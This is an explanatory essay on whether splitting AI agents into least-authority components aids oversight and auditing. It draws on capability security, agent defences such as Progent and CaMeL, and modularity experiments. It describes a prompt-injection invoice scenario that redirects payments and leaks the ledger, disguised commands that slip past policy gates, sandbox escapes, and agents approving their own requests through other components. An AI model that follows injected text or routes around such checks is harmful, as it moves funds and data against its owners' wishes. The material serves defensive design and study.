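# Does splitting AI agents into least-authority components make them easier to oversee and audit?

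## The claim and the systems it concerns

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment service. A developer can build an agent as one model with every permission the job requires, or divide the job among several components, give each only the permissions its part needs, and fix the form of what they can pass to each other. Security engineers recommend the divided design, called least-authority decomposition, because it limits the damage when one component goes wrong. Many of its advocates add that it also makes it easier for people to see what the system is doing and, afterwards, what it did. This second claim does not follow from the first, because limiting what a component can do does not necessarily make its actions easier to inspect.

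### Agents, components and interfaces

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" while it carries out a task. Unlike a program that follows a fixed script, the model chooses which tools to call as it works. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes the usual loop. At each step, the system collects an observation from its surroundings, retrieves relevant notes from memory and has the model propose an action. If the proposal passes a check, the software executes the tool call, which changes both the surroundings and the memory for the next step. A trace is the time-ordered record of one run, including its prompts, messages, tool calls and results.

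A component is one part of an agent system, with its own instructions, inputs and permissions. Some components are language models and others are ordinary code. The coordinator, which many papers call an orchestrator, assigns work to the other components and collects their results. An interface defines what may pass between two components. It can be as loose as "any text" or as tight as four fields, each with a fixed type.

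A company might use an AI assistant to handle supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by mail, the assistant has to find the matching order in the ledger, check that the company has not already paid, pay the invoice and tell the supplier. In version one, a single agent reads mail, reads the ledger, pays and sends mail, and everything it has read stays in one long context, while version two divides the same job among separate components.

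| Component | Power it holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reads incoming mail | A record with four fields: supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account |
| Matcher | Reads the ledger | "Match" or "no match", with an order number |
| Payer | Makes payments | A payment reference or an error code |
| Notifier | Sends mail | A delivery receipt |
| Coordinator | None of the four | Tasks for the others, and the results they need |

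Version one closely resembles an invented but realistic scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and starts to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity.

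An attacker may not need to break into a tool, because text in material an agent reads can make the agent follow a stranger's instructions. This is called prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of an incoming mail as one stream of words, and it does not reliably keep them apart. A false invoice could include a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the recipient to pay a new account and forward the ledger for reconciliation. In version one, the model that reads this line can also make the payment and forward the ledger. In version two, the line reaches the Reader, which cannot pay, open the ledger or send mail.

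### Permission and authority

However, the Reader fills in the bank-account field. If the injected line changes that field, and no later component compares the account with the one on file, the Payer sends the money to the attacker. In that case, the Reader had authority over the payment even though it never had permission to pay anybody.

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005), a paper on secure programming, distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is an action that a component may perform directly. Authority is everything the component can bring about, directly or by causing other components to act. The coordinator in version two is the extreme case, because it holds none of the four powers, yet every payment follows from a message it sent. Someone who counts only permissions will rank it as the most harmless part of the system, even though it may well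 be the most dangerous in terms of authority.

Least authority is the rule that each component gets only the authority its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. How much a task needs depends on how the request arrives. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must already have the right to open any file the user might name, which means the user's whole file system. The command `cat`, in the form they describe, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, one for reading and one for writing, and needs no other access.

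The Payer could follow either pattern. If it receives an account number as text and holds a standing right to pay anyone, it resembles `cp`. If it receives a single-use right with each approved invoice to pay one amount to one account on file, it resembles `cat`. Both designs have the same boxes in the diagram. The second also respects the time limit in the rule. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* similarly recommends that agents in general have permissions that last for one task or, where that is not feasible, expire after a set time.

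### Oversight and audit

Oversight means watching and steering a system while it works, with the power to stop or correct it. Auditing means working out afterwards what the system did, whether it broke a rule and which part was responsible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask for live monitoring and interruption during a task, human approval at decision points, and auditing and reversibility once the task is over.

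Oversight takes place while an action can still be stopped, whereas an audit examines it afterwards. An accounts clerk oversees payments by holding back a suspicious one on the morning it falls due. An investigator who asks in March why 40,000 euros left the company in January is conducting an audit. The clerk has perhaps a minute, so a short summary containing the odd field may be more useful than the full trace. The investigator has weeks, but cannot recover anything that nobody recorded. A design can therefore help one of them without helping the other, or even make the other's work harder. For example, a log of every message would help the investigator, but showing all those messages to the clerk would bury the one that mattered.

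### Where the claim comes from

The idea is about fifty years old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, asks that every program and every user work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added a reason that concerns inspection: the rule keeps interactions among privileged programs to a minimum, so that when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. They offer no measurements for this, and it takes up a sentence or two, but the oversight claim is already there. (Miller and colleagues later remarked that it is unclear whether "least privilege" meant least permission or least authority.)

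Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which is why they call it the unit of accountability. A log can show components as separate actors only if the system treats them as separate principals. If all the components of version two use one login, the bank's records will show a single actor, however the developer divided the work.

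David Parnas argued in the 1970s that a module should reveal to other modules only the information they need. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro added that a module should also receive only the authority it needs for its task, and they describe the resulting discipline as an extreme form of good modular engineering. They report that several programmers who had learned it followed it even in programs where security was not a concern, and that their code was more modular and easier to maintain as a result. This is testimony from enthusiasts, with no comparison group, but it matters because it links least authority to understanding a program. Where permissions follow module boundaries, a list of what each module may do also shows roughly how the program is organized.

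Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in their position paper, *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They call for systems of agents with deliberately limited capabilities, tools and resources, combined in a way people can understand. The proposal is related to Eric Drexler's earlier proposals for building AI out of bounded services. Their central argument is about what happens when one component combines several capabilities. Suppose a harm requires private information, a way for a stranger's instructions to enter, and a way to communicate with the outside. A single component with all three can read hostile text and leak data without anyone observing the steps in between. If no component has all three, the harm has to cross an interface between components, where people can log, filter or block it.

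Hyland and colleagues derive most of the benefits at issue from this design. Monitors can check whether a planner is bypassing a verifier, or whether an executor is acting without an approved plan. Investigators can trace a failure to a particular component or channel. A verifier can test each component against a narrow contract that specifies which outputs must follow from which inputs, instead of having to certify an entire general-purpose model.

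They are candid about what could go wrong. A group of limited agents may behave in ways that are harder to predict than the behaviour of one model. A coordinator with unrestricted context and authority may simply recreate the single agent one level up. And good parts do not guarantee a good whole. If the components satisfy local contracts *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, and *G* is the property that people want from the system, then in general

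$$P_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge P_n \nRightarrow G.$$

The invoice assistant shows how this can happen. A supplier sends the same invoice twice within a minute. The Reader copies both correctly. The Matcher checks both against the ledger before the first payment appears there, and correctly reports that each matches an unpaid order. The Payer pays both as instructed, so the company loses money even though every component kept its contract. Hyland and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that these systems may be "less mechanistically transparent but more governable", provided that communication stays in legible channels and somebody monitors it. They support this position with arguments, analogies and citations, but do not test whether human overseers do better with such a system.

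Official guidance presents dividing work among agents both as a remedy and as a reason an audit can fail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separate roles, called Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries between them. That is nearly version two. Their document also describes a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents approve payments together, each within a limited scope, and a payment goes wrong. Because the decision was spread across the chain and the logs are fragmented, it becomes hard to determine which component or design choice caused the error. Like the procurement story, this is a scenario, not a reported incident. Whether division helps or hinders an audit is partly an empirical question, and it depends on what exactly the developer divided.

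### Splitting work, splitting permissions, fixing interfaces

Microsoft advises developers to build agents with "isolated permissions, clear interfaces, and narrow responsibilities", and contrasts them with an "everything agent" that has many tools and loosely defined duties. The advice is sensible, but it combines three properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Splitting the work means giving different parts of the task to different components. A developer could run the Reader, Matcher, Payer and Notifier as four models with separate instructions that all use the same all-powerful account. The diagram would look like version two, but an attacker who injected an instruction through the mail could exploit nearly the same powers as in version one.

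A system can limit an agent's permissions without dividing its work among components. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its intended actions as code in the programming language Scala 3, and a type checker examines the code before it runs. The checker rejects code that forges an access right, affects the outside world in ways it isn't permitted to, or leaks information from a computation that should have no effects. In tests on two standard sets of agent tasks, τ²-bench and SWE-bench Lite, agents wrote code that met these rules with no significant loss in performance.

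A single agent can also use fixed interfaces. Xu notes that agents increasingly act through typed tool schemas, where the model proposes a call and software checks that it has the right fields and obeys policy before it runs. Version one could have a payment tool that accepts only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The agent would keep all four of its powers, but every payment would leave a record with the same fields, so payments could be compared.

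In the reverse case, a system divides both work and permissions, but its components write to each other in free prose. Hyland and colleagues warn that a collection of agents without explicit interfaces can reproduce the opacity of a single model at a higher level. In version two, if the Reader sent the coordinator a paragraph about each invoice instead of the four fields, it could pass on the injected instruction word for word.

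A study that compares one large agent with a team of small ones usually changes several of these things together, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one of them. Auditors might do better with the team because of its fixed record format, which the single agent could also have had. They might do worse because the components exchange loosely structured messages, even if each component's permissions are tightly restricted.

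### The claim in testable parts

"Easier to oversee and audit" covers several benefits, and some could hold while others fail. A fair test compares the divided system with a single agent that does the same job and keeps equally good logs. The first seven parts below are ways the division might help. The last two are conditions without which the person in charge might never benefit.

1. Limits on authority rule out causes. If the contents of the ledger leak, an auditor can strike off every component that could neither obtain those contents nor cause another component to release them.
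2. A person can understand one component from its own instructions or code and its interfaces, without reading the rest of the system.
3. A stated interface between two language models exposes what passes between them, and nothing important travels by another route or hides inside the permitted fields.
4. Records made at the boundaries provide provenance: they show which inputs and steps a given action came from, so that an auditor can trace a payment back to the mail that prompted it.
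5. When a run fails, investigators identify the component and the step that caused the failure more often, or sooner, than they would with a single agent. Researchers call this task failure attribution.
6. Overseers who could not judge a whole task can judge small pieces of it with little context, and sound judgements of the pieces add up to a sound judgement of the whole. This is the hope behind factored cognition, the approach of solving hard problems through many small subtasks.
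7. A monitor, meaning a person, program or model that reads an agent's behaviour and flags misconduct, catches more when it follows the reasoning and actions of one narrow component than when it follows a general agent.
8. Most of the behaviour that matters is visible in some component. The double payment, in which every part did its job, is the kind of case that counts against this.
9. The people responsible can take in what the divided system puts in front of them. Five clean logs are worth little to a clerk who has time to read one.

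## How limits on authority narrow what an auditor must check

An investigator trying to find out why 40,000 euros left the company in January can read the trace from the beginning and look for the step that went wrong. It may be quicker to first identify which components could have moved the money and read only their parts of the trace. Ruling out components this way works even when the trace is incomplete, because it depends on what a component could do rather than what the trace shows it did. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the language model inside the component. It fails if the limits weren't enforced, or if the investigator overlooks a component that could have caused the payment through another one.

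### References that grant access

The argument is clearest in the object-capability model, which builds programs out of objects, small units that hold data and respond to messages. An object reaches anything outside itself through a reference. In Miller and colleagues' definition, a reference names a particular object, provides the means of reaching it and grants the right to use it, and these functions can't be separated. The system needs no separate table of access rights, because the map of which objects hold references to which others is also the map of permissions.

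An object B can get a reference to C in only four ways. B may hold it when the program starts. B may create C, in which case B is at first the only holder. B's creator may supply the reference when creating B. Or an object A that already holds references to both B and C may send B the reference to C in a message. Two groups of objects with no references between them therefore stay unconnected, and if a few objects link the groups, only those objects can connect them further. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) points out that a developer who distrusts an object can withhold every reference to it from a trusted group, so that no object in the group can pass it anything. An auditor checking whether something crossed from one group to the other needs to read only the objects that link them.

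Most computer systems work differently. The bank's software keeps a list of accounts that may pay. When a program running under one of those accounts makes a request, the software checks which account it came from. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, because the program uses a right without selecting it. They add that such lists usually name user accounts rather than individual running programs, because programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep the list current. If all the components share an account on the list, any of them can therefore request a payment.

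The model also requires that programs cannot pass references around as ordinary data. Otherwise, according to a 1984 argument that Miller, Yee and Shapiro retell, a program with low security clearance could store its right to write to a low-level file inside that same file. A program with high clearance, which may read low-level files but not write to them, could then pick up the right and use it to copy secrets into the file. Most capability systems prevent this by keeping rights and data apart. Systems that represent a right as a string of characters need another safeguard, which some of them have.

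An agent can also hold rights as strings of text, such as a payment key. If the key is in a model's prompt, the model can copy it into any message, and every component that receives the message can then make payments. For an auditor to rule out components by the rights they lack, the developer has to keep the key in ordinary code outside the model and let the model only request payments.

### The authority graph of the invoice assistant

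In version two of the invoice assistant, the references run as follows. Each arrow means "can send requests to".

```
                ┌──> Reader ────> incoming mail
                ├──> Matcher ───> ledger
Coordinator ────┤
                ├──> Payer ─────> bank payments
                └──> Notifier ──> outgoing mail
```

A permission list contains only the four arrows on the right, so it omits the authority over payments that the coordinator has through the Payer. If one component can make another act, it has some authority over whatever the other can do. The investigator therefore has to follow the arrows backwards from the bank and treat every component they reach as a suspect.

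Replies matter as well as requests, since the Reader influences payments only through the record it returns to the coordinator. So the investigator needs a fuller graph, with an arrow from *u* to *v* whenever anything that *u* sends, whether request or reply, can change what *v* does. The suspects for an event *x* are then

$$S(x) = \{\,u : \text{some path of arrows leads from } u \text{ to } x\,\}$$

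and the investigator can strike off everything outside *S*(*x*).

Applied mechanically to version two, this rule excludes none of the four components. The coordinator instructs all of them and receives their replies, so a path leads from every component to every effect. Even the Notifier, which returns only a delivery receipt, has a path to the bank. That path could matter in practice if the coordinator is a language model and a receipt can contain free text, because a hostile mail server could then put an instruction in the receipt.

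To rule out a component, the investigator has to consider what each arrow can carry. A receipt that can only read "delivered" or "failed" cannot direct the coordinator to a new bank account. The single-use payment right helps much more. Suppose the Matcher is ordinary code that issues one right per approved invoice, each for one amount and one account on file, and the Payer accepts nothing else. The coordinator can deliver, delay or lose the right, but cannot change the amount or the account. If money went to an account that was never on file, the investigator can rule out the Reader, the coordinator and the Notifier, leaving the Matcher, the Payer and anyone who can edit the supplier accounts.

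For a different question, the auditor must check some of the excluded components again. If the money went to a genuine supplier who had sent no invoice, the Reader could be responsible, because it could have reported details that matched that supplier's open order. The permission list showed that the Matcher could only read the ledger, but it now has more authority over payments than any other component except the Payer.

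In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that look only at the access graph. Such analyses had supposedly proved that capability systems cannot enforce some basic policies, including revocation (taking access back). Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe a way to revoke access in which Alice gives Bob a reference to a go-between that forwards his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that stops the forwarding. Nobody can take Bob's reference away, but once Alice uses the switch, it no longer reaches Carol. An auditor who looked only at the access graph, without reading the go-between's code, would conclude that Bob's access to Carol was permanent.

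The graph can also change during a run, because a message may carry a reference. The investigator needs either the graph as it stood when the payment went out or an upper bound that includes every reference a component could ever have obtained. In either case, the code that hands out the first references belongs on the list. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical mail program, whose startup module gives the address book, the encryption library and the network code their separate shares of authority. That module could compromise everything the user entrusts to the program, so they advise that it should do almost nothing else.

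### The confused deputy

A component can also do harm while staying within its permissions. The standard example is a compiler that is allowed to write to a file called BILL, where it records what users owe. It also lets users name a file for debugging output. If a user enters "BILL", the compiler overwrites the billing records. The system allows this because the compiler has permission to write to the file, even though the user does not. A program that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority is called a confused deputy.

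Under the object-capability model, the compiler would hold one reference to the billing file, BILL, and the user would supply a second reference to the debugging file instead of a file name. A user without a reference to BILL could not pass it off as the debugging file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro say that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs. The compiler would still have to use each reference for its intended purpose, but it could tell the two apart.

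A Payer that takes an account number as text and has a standing right to pay anyone is in the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote the false invoice supplies the account number, and the Payer uses its own right to pay that account. An auditor who searches the January records for a breach of permissions will find none, because the Payer was allowed to pay. The auditor should instead check who chose the account number. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes language-model agents as confused deputies by construction, because they act on natural-language instructions that an attacker may have written or contaminated.

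### How much a reviewer can leave unread

Exclusion is also useful before anything goes wrong, when a reviewer wants to establish that a program cannot do a particular kind of harm. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) designed Joe-E, a subset of Java that follows the object-capability model, with such reviews in mind. Their first example is a log with a single operation, which adds an entry at the end. To confirm that no part of a Joe-E program can alter or remove an entry, a reviewer needs to read only the few lines that define the log.

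In ordinary Java, those same lines guarantee very little. Another part of the program could edit the log using reflection, which can ignore the "private" label on data, or a native method, which Java's safety rules do not bind. The reviewer would have to read the whole application to rule out both. Joe-E removes these facilities. It also keeps references out of global variables, which every part of a program can read, and blocks the library functions that would let any code write to the file where the log ends up.

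In a second example, from an online game, two short pieces of code define a currency and the purses that hold it. Only somebody with a reference to the currency can create new money. A reviewer can confirm from those two pieces that players cannot create money by trading, even if the rest of the program contains malicious code. That review does not show whether one player cheated another. Mettler and colleagues call the code that a security property depends on its "trusted computing base", and they recommend designing programs so that each property has a small one.

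One unrestricted component can undo much of the reduction in review work. If an application mixes Joe-E with ordinary Java, the Java code can break into the Joe-E objects, so a reviewer has to read all of the Java as carefully as before. The same would be true of an agent system if one component could run any command on the machine where the others keep their keys.

An auditor who has narrowed a question about a Joe-E program to one short piece of code can read it and work out what it will do on any input, but nobody can do this with a language model. The auditor can still rule out a model that lacks the access needed to violate a property, but cannot clear one that has that access by reading it. Developers can make part of the system checkable by reading if they write the components that guard important properties as ordinary code, as in the version of the Matcher that issues payment rights.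 CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, likewise enforces its policies in an interpreter outside its two models.

The Joe-E examples show that a reviewer can reach a sound conclusion after reading much less code. There is less evidence on whether reviewers do so in practice. In 2002 David Wagner and Dean Tribble analysed the security of the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written in the capability language E and designed to display pages safely even if the plug-in that draws them is malicious. Miller and colleagues cite that analysis as a review of a proof of concept, but do not report what it found or how much work it took.

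Ka-Ping Yee and Wagner went further with Pvote, a voting program they made as easy to verify as they could. They deliberately put at least one bug in it and asked reviewers to find it. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's account of the set-up. The reviewers knew which file contained the bug and which 100 lines to search. They had a document arguing in detail that the original program was secure, and they could question its developers. Because the exercise imitated an insider attack, the developers warned that they might lie. They promised, however, to answer truthfully any factual question whose answer a reviewer could check mechanically or against an independent source. They also chose a bug that would not show up in the trial votes election officials normally use to test a machine.

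Yee and Wagner thus gave their reviewers a more complete account of where the bug could not be than most auditors will ever get. Even so, when Wagner posted the exercise as a challenge, he gave people who wanted to try it the entire program, because they might need to understand how the parts interact. Auditors who know where a fault must be still need to understand the code around it. Wagner did not reveal the bug or how the reviewers had done, so the account supports a point about method but provides no success rate.

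### Agents with enforced limits

Several recent systems, including Progent (Shi et al., 2025), put limits of this kind around language models. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), Progent lets developers write fixed rules that restrict an agent's tool calls to what the task needs, and its published results cover security and usefulness on three sets of tests. If Progent blocked payments to accounts not on file, an investigator could rule out such payments even in version one of the invoice assistant.

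Iyer and Babu instead change which tools an agent can see. An agent that has to summarise a mail has no need to send, forward or delete one, so their system hides those tools. For each tool *t*, a developer writes a contract that lists the facts needed to run it, *R*ₜ, and the authorisations needed to make it available, α*ₜ*. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, then a tool that carries risk becomes available only when

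$$R_t \subseteq s \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_t \subseteq s.$$

A step must also lie on a shortest suitable path to the goal, with a penalty added for risky steps. For example, sending an email might require a confirmed recipient. Only trusted steps, such as the user's confirmation, may establish an authorisation, and text retrieved from outside never can.

On a controlled set of tasks, the system never exposed high-risk tools without authorisation, and agents made none of the high-risk calls that the injected instructions aimed for. The agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. Seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The defence failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text forge an authorisation. The system also does not prevent misuse of a tool after a legitimate authorisation, such as a payment with the wrong amount.

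An investigator could use these contracts to work out which calls were possible at any step, provided the surrounding software refused calls to hidden tools. That moves some of the auditing to the contracts, because somebody has to check that the risk labels are right and that no untrusted step can create an authorisation. Two people labelled the tools for the tests and resolved disagreements by choosing the higher risk. The labels apply to one tool at a time, so they miss cases where harmless tools become dangerous in combination.

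Jing's own system comes closest to version two. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects each one, an executor carries out the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. The gate is ordinary code with fixed rules. Each approval works once, and only for the exact bytes that the gate checked. The 313 test cases included 54 normal tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation, for instance by writing a file's location in an unusual form. The comparison uses 117 of these attempts, because PowerShell, the Windows command shell used in the tests, rejects the other five as unknown commands whatever the gate decides.

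| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox restricts which files a program can change, whatever the program requests. The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came entirely from the sandbox, and Jing warns against crediting it to the division of roles. The sandbox also made the agent less useful. It blocked six of the 54 normal tasks, while the gate refused none, because the gate's rules allowed the agent to write to the temporary folder and the sandbox did not. An auditor who checked only the gate's rules would have wrongly concluded that the agent could write there.

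In a separate test, Jing tried the easier alternative of instructing the model to seek approval before any dangerous action. Three models from different families judged 150 of the cases, five times each. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. (These figures, like those in the table, count a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request.) At most one of 30 normal tasks failed to go ahead, so the instruction interfered with normal tasks less than the sandbox did, although the two tests used different samples.

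The models' answers also varied between runs. Five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at a setting meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. An investigator who reruns such a model on the January payment therefore learns little about its original decision. The gate would return the same answer every time, given the recorded action and the policy in force in January. This helps auditing, but the benefit comes from using fixed rules, not from separating the planner from the executor.

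Jing's gate and its supporting code come to 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, which one person could read in a few days, but design review found none of the four defects that the tests exposed. One defect was that the system checked the description of an approved action and not the file about to run, so an attacker could get approval and then swap the file. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file before Jing fixed the fault. Another defect let an agent reuse an approval. A third, an undefined variable, made certain requests fail every time, and these failures looked like strictness in the summary figures. The fourth lost log entries when several processes wrote at once. Jing is the paper's only author, so this is weak evidence about what an independent reviewer would have caught, but it is a direct example of review missing faults in a small body of code that there was every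 reason to inspect.

Jing's paper and Iyer and Babu's measure attacks, completed tasks and the behaviour of the software. Neither paper measures how well people can explain what an agent did. A fall in successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% means that an auditor will have fewer incidents to investigate, but these experiments don't show whether each investigation is faster or more accurate.

Jing also raises an objection from industry that applies to any divided system. Separating duties works among employees because nobody can approve their own request, but agents may be able to do so by routing requests through each other. In version two, the coordinator requests the Matcher's verdict and passes it to the Payer. If the verdict is plain text, the coordinator can write "match" itself. The authority graph therefore shows that the coordinator alone can trigger a payment, even though the diagram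 shows two components that must agree before money leaves the company.

### Limits on paper and limits in practice

Some agents are divided into named components but don't limit the authority of each one. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw that run on a user's own computer. To turn a user's request into an action, such an agent passes data through a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a permission gate and several other parts. All of them run with the agent's full privileges, so an auditor must check every one, because a fault in any of them can reach the shell, the files and the stored passwords.

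Without limits on authority, an auditor has to search all of the code. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two programs that scan source code for known kinds of weakness, and tested them on 217 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities that they had not used in writing the rules. The rules raised the share detected from 21.7% to 66.8% with one scanner and from 13.8% to 75.1% with the other. On live code, however, they produced so many false alarms that people had to do substantial sorting by hand. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same search on an agent with internal limits, so the results do not show how much work such limits would save. The results also show that enforcement code needs inspection like any other code, because a permission gate shown in the design diagram cannot stop an action if it runs after that action.

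Jing's sandbox shows that a real limit can differ from its description. The 7.7% in the table relies on a simplified model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the actual sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect, or 7.6%. The model had also predicted five successes among these attacks, but none of those five occurred. It assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it. The actual sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the working folder, but blocked deletion only on the same disk volume. One attack deleted a file on another volume, and the system reported success without any warning. An investigator who had relied on the sandbox's description to rule out the agent as the cause of that deletion would have been wrong.

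In the same experiments, an agent accidentally had more authority than Jing intended. To measure how much the sandbox contributed, Jing ran the attacks again with it switched off, redirecting them to a copy of the system to prevent damage. Two of them reached the live system anyway, through a network route that Windows keeps for administrators, and deleted a protected file. An automatic check after each case detected the change, and Jing restored the file. Before repeating the test, Jing removed six attacks that could still have reached the live system.

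## What experiments on software say about modules and understanding

An auditor who has ruled out most of a system's components still has to read the rest. Advocates of splitting agents into components expect this to be manageable, because a person should be able to understand each component on its own. Programmers have long hoped for the same from modules, and researchers have tested this in experiments since about 1980. The results are mixed, partly because there are many ways to divide a program.

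### Two ways to divide one program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) quotes a textbook's claim that programmers can trace errors to specific modules and so search less code. He notes that such advice usually leaves out how to choose the modules, and that the systems most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular. To show that the choice matters, he divides one small program into modules in two different ways.

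The program makes an index from a list of lines. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. "Least authority agents" also yields "authority agents least" and "agents least authority". The program then prints all these versions, called circular shifts, in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a line under any of its words.

One division follows the order of processing. An Input module reads the lines and packs them into memory, four characters to a machine word. Circular Shift builds a table of where each shift begins, Alphabetizer sorts the table, and Output prints the result. A fifth module, Master Control, runs the others in sequence. Each module is small and has a defined interface, and Parnas thought most programmers would choose a similar division. However, the interfaces are the tables themselves, so whoever writes Output must know how Input packed the characters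 and what the addresses in the sorted table refer to.

In the other division, a Line Storage module holds the text, and other modules reach it only through functions such as CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. Circular Shifter offers similar functions, as if it held a longer list containing every shift. Alphabetizer's function ITH(*i*) returns the number of the shift that comes *i*-th in alphabetical order. Each module hides one design decision from the others, a principle Parnas calls information hiding.

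He compared the divisions by listing five decisions that a developer might well change later.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected when each step is a module | Modules affected under information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | All | Line Storage |
| Making a table of shifts instead of storing them in full | Circular Shift, Alphabetizer, Output | Circular Shifter |
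| Sorting everything once, in advance | Alphabetizer, Output | Alphabetizer |

Anyone can check this table against the two designs, but Parnas's argument about understanding is less firm. To understand Output in the step-by-step division, a person needs to know something about three other modules, because the tables make sense only in light of how those modules work. He concludes that this system "will only be comprehensible as a whole". He calls it "my subjective judgment" that the information-hiding version avoids this problem. He had used that version successfully in undergraduate projects, but he did not test whether readers understood it better.

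Parnas acknowledged that a good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, so it had none of the difficulties that make modules necessary. He asked readers to treat it as if it were large. He also thought flowcharts, which lead to a division by steps, had worked well enough for programs of 5,000 to 10,000 instructions.

### Experiments with programmers

Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, tested a question close to Parnas's. They gave each of 48 experienced programmers one of eight versions of the same program and a quiz of twenty questions about it. The program was either undivided or in one of three modular forms, each with and without comments. In one modular form the modules were abstract data types, each of which kept some data together with the only operations that could touch it, much as Line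 Storage does. Programmers who read this form did significantly better than those who read the undivided program or either of the other modular forms. Comments also helped. The experiment therefore supports Parnas's judgment, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from every kind of module.

A few years later Korson and Vaishnavi measured how long programmers took to change two versions of a program for stock control and sales. The modular version, about 1,000 lines of Pascal, used information hiding to keep the change in one place. They made the undivided version, about 1,400 lines, by replacing each procedure call with the procedure's full text. The times for the two versions differed greatly. *Verification of Results in Software Maintenance Through External Replication*, by Daly, Brooks and colleagues (1994), describes an attempt to reproduce this result with different people.

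| Average time to make the change | Modular version | Undivided version |
|---|---|---|
| Korson and Vaishnavi | 19.3 minutes | 85.9 minutes |
| Replication | 48 minutes | 59.1 minutes |

The 11-minute gap in the replication was not statistically significant. In *Replication's Role in Software Engineering* (2008), Brooks, Roper and colleagues, who ran the replication, say that the result shocked them and that they searched their data for reasons. One reason was that random assignment had, by bad luck, given the undivided program to nine people who were all among the twelve fastest in a preliminary test. Giving the harder program to the abler programmers could have hidden a real advantage of dividing it.

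*Modular vs. monolithic programs*, a blog post that reanalyses both sets of data, points out that the replication covered only one of the original four experiments. Across all four, it estimates that the effect of modularity was about twice the size of the differences between individual programmers, which its author had not seen for any technique before. But only seven professionals and nine students took part, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the data cannot show how much people improved with practice. The people in the replication were also slower than Korson's participants on the modular program but faster on the undivided one, a pattern that the post notes ability alone doesn't explain.

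In the replication, the two people who finished the task fastest on the undivided program wrote in a questionnaire that they had no real understanding of the code; they had just found the lines to edit and edited them. The four slowest people on the modular program had all tried to understand more of it than the task required. Time to complete a change is thus a poor measure of understanding. This is the replication's most useful finding for oversight, because an auditor needs to understand the program without changing it.

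Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023) measured code modification and understanding separately in *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*. Forty students in Auckland had 30 minutes to change the order in which a Java program printed a list of names. Half received a design in which one line near the top of a file decided the order. The other half received a design in which the ten lines that decided it were in the middle of a 65-line method. Everyone also answered four questions about which classes and methods displayed the output and which ordered it.

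| | More modular design | Less modular design |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the change | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average score on the four questions | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Answered all four correctly | 7 | 11 |
| Answered all four correctly and completed the change | 7 | 3 |

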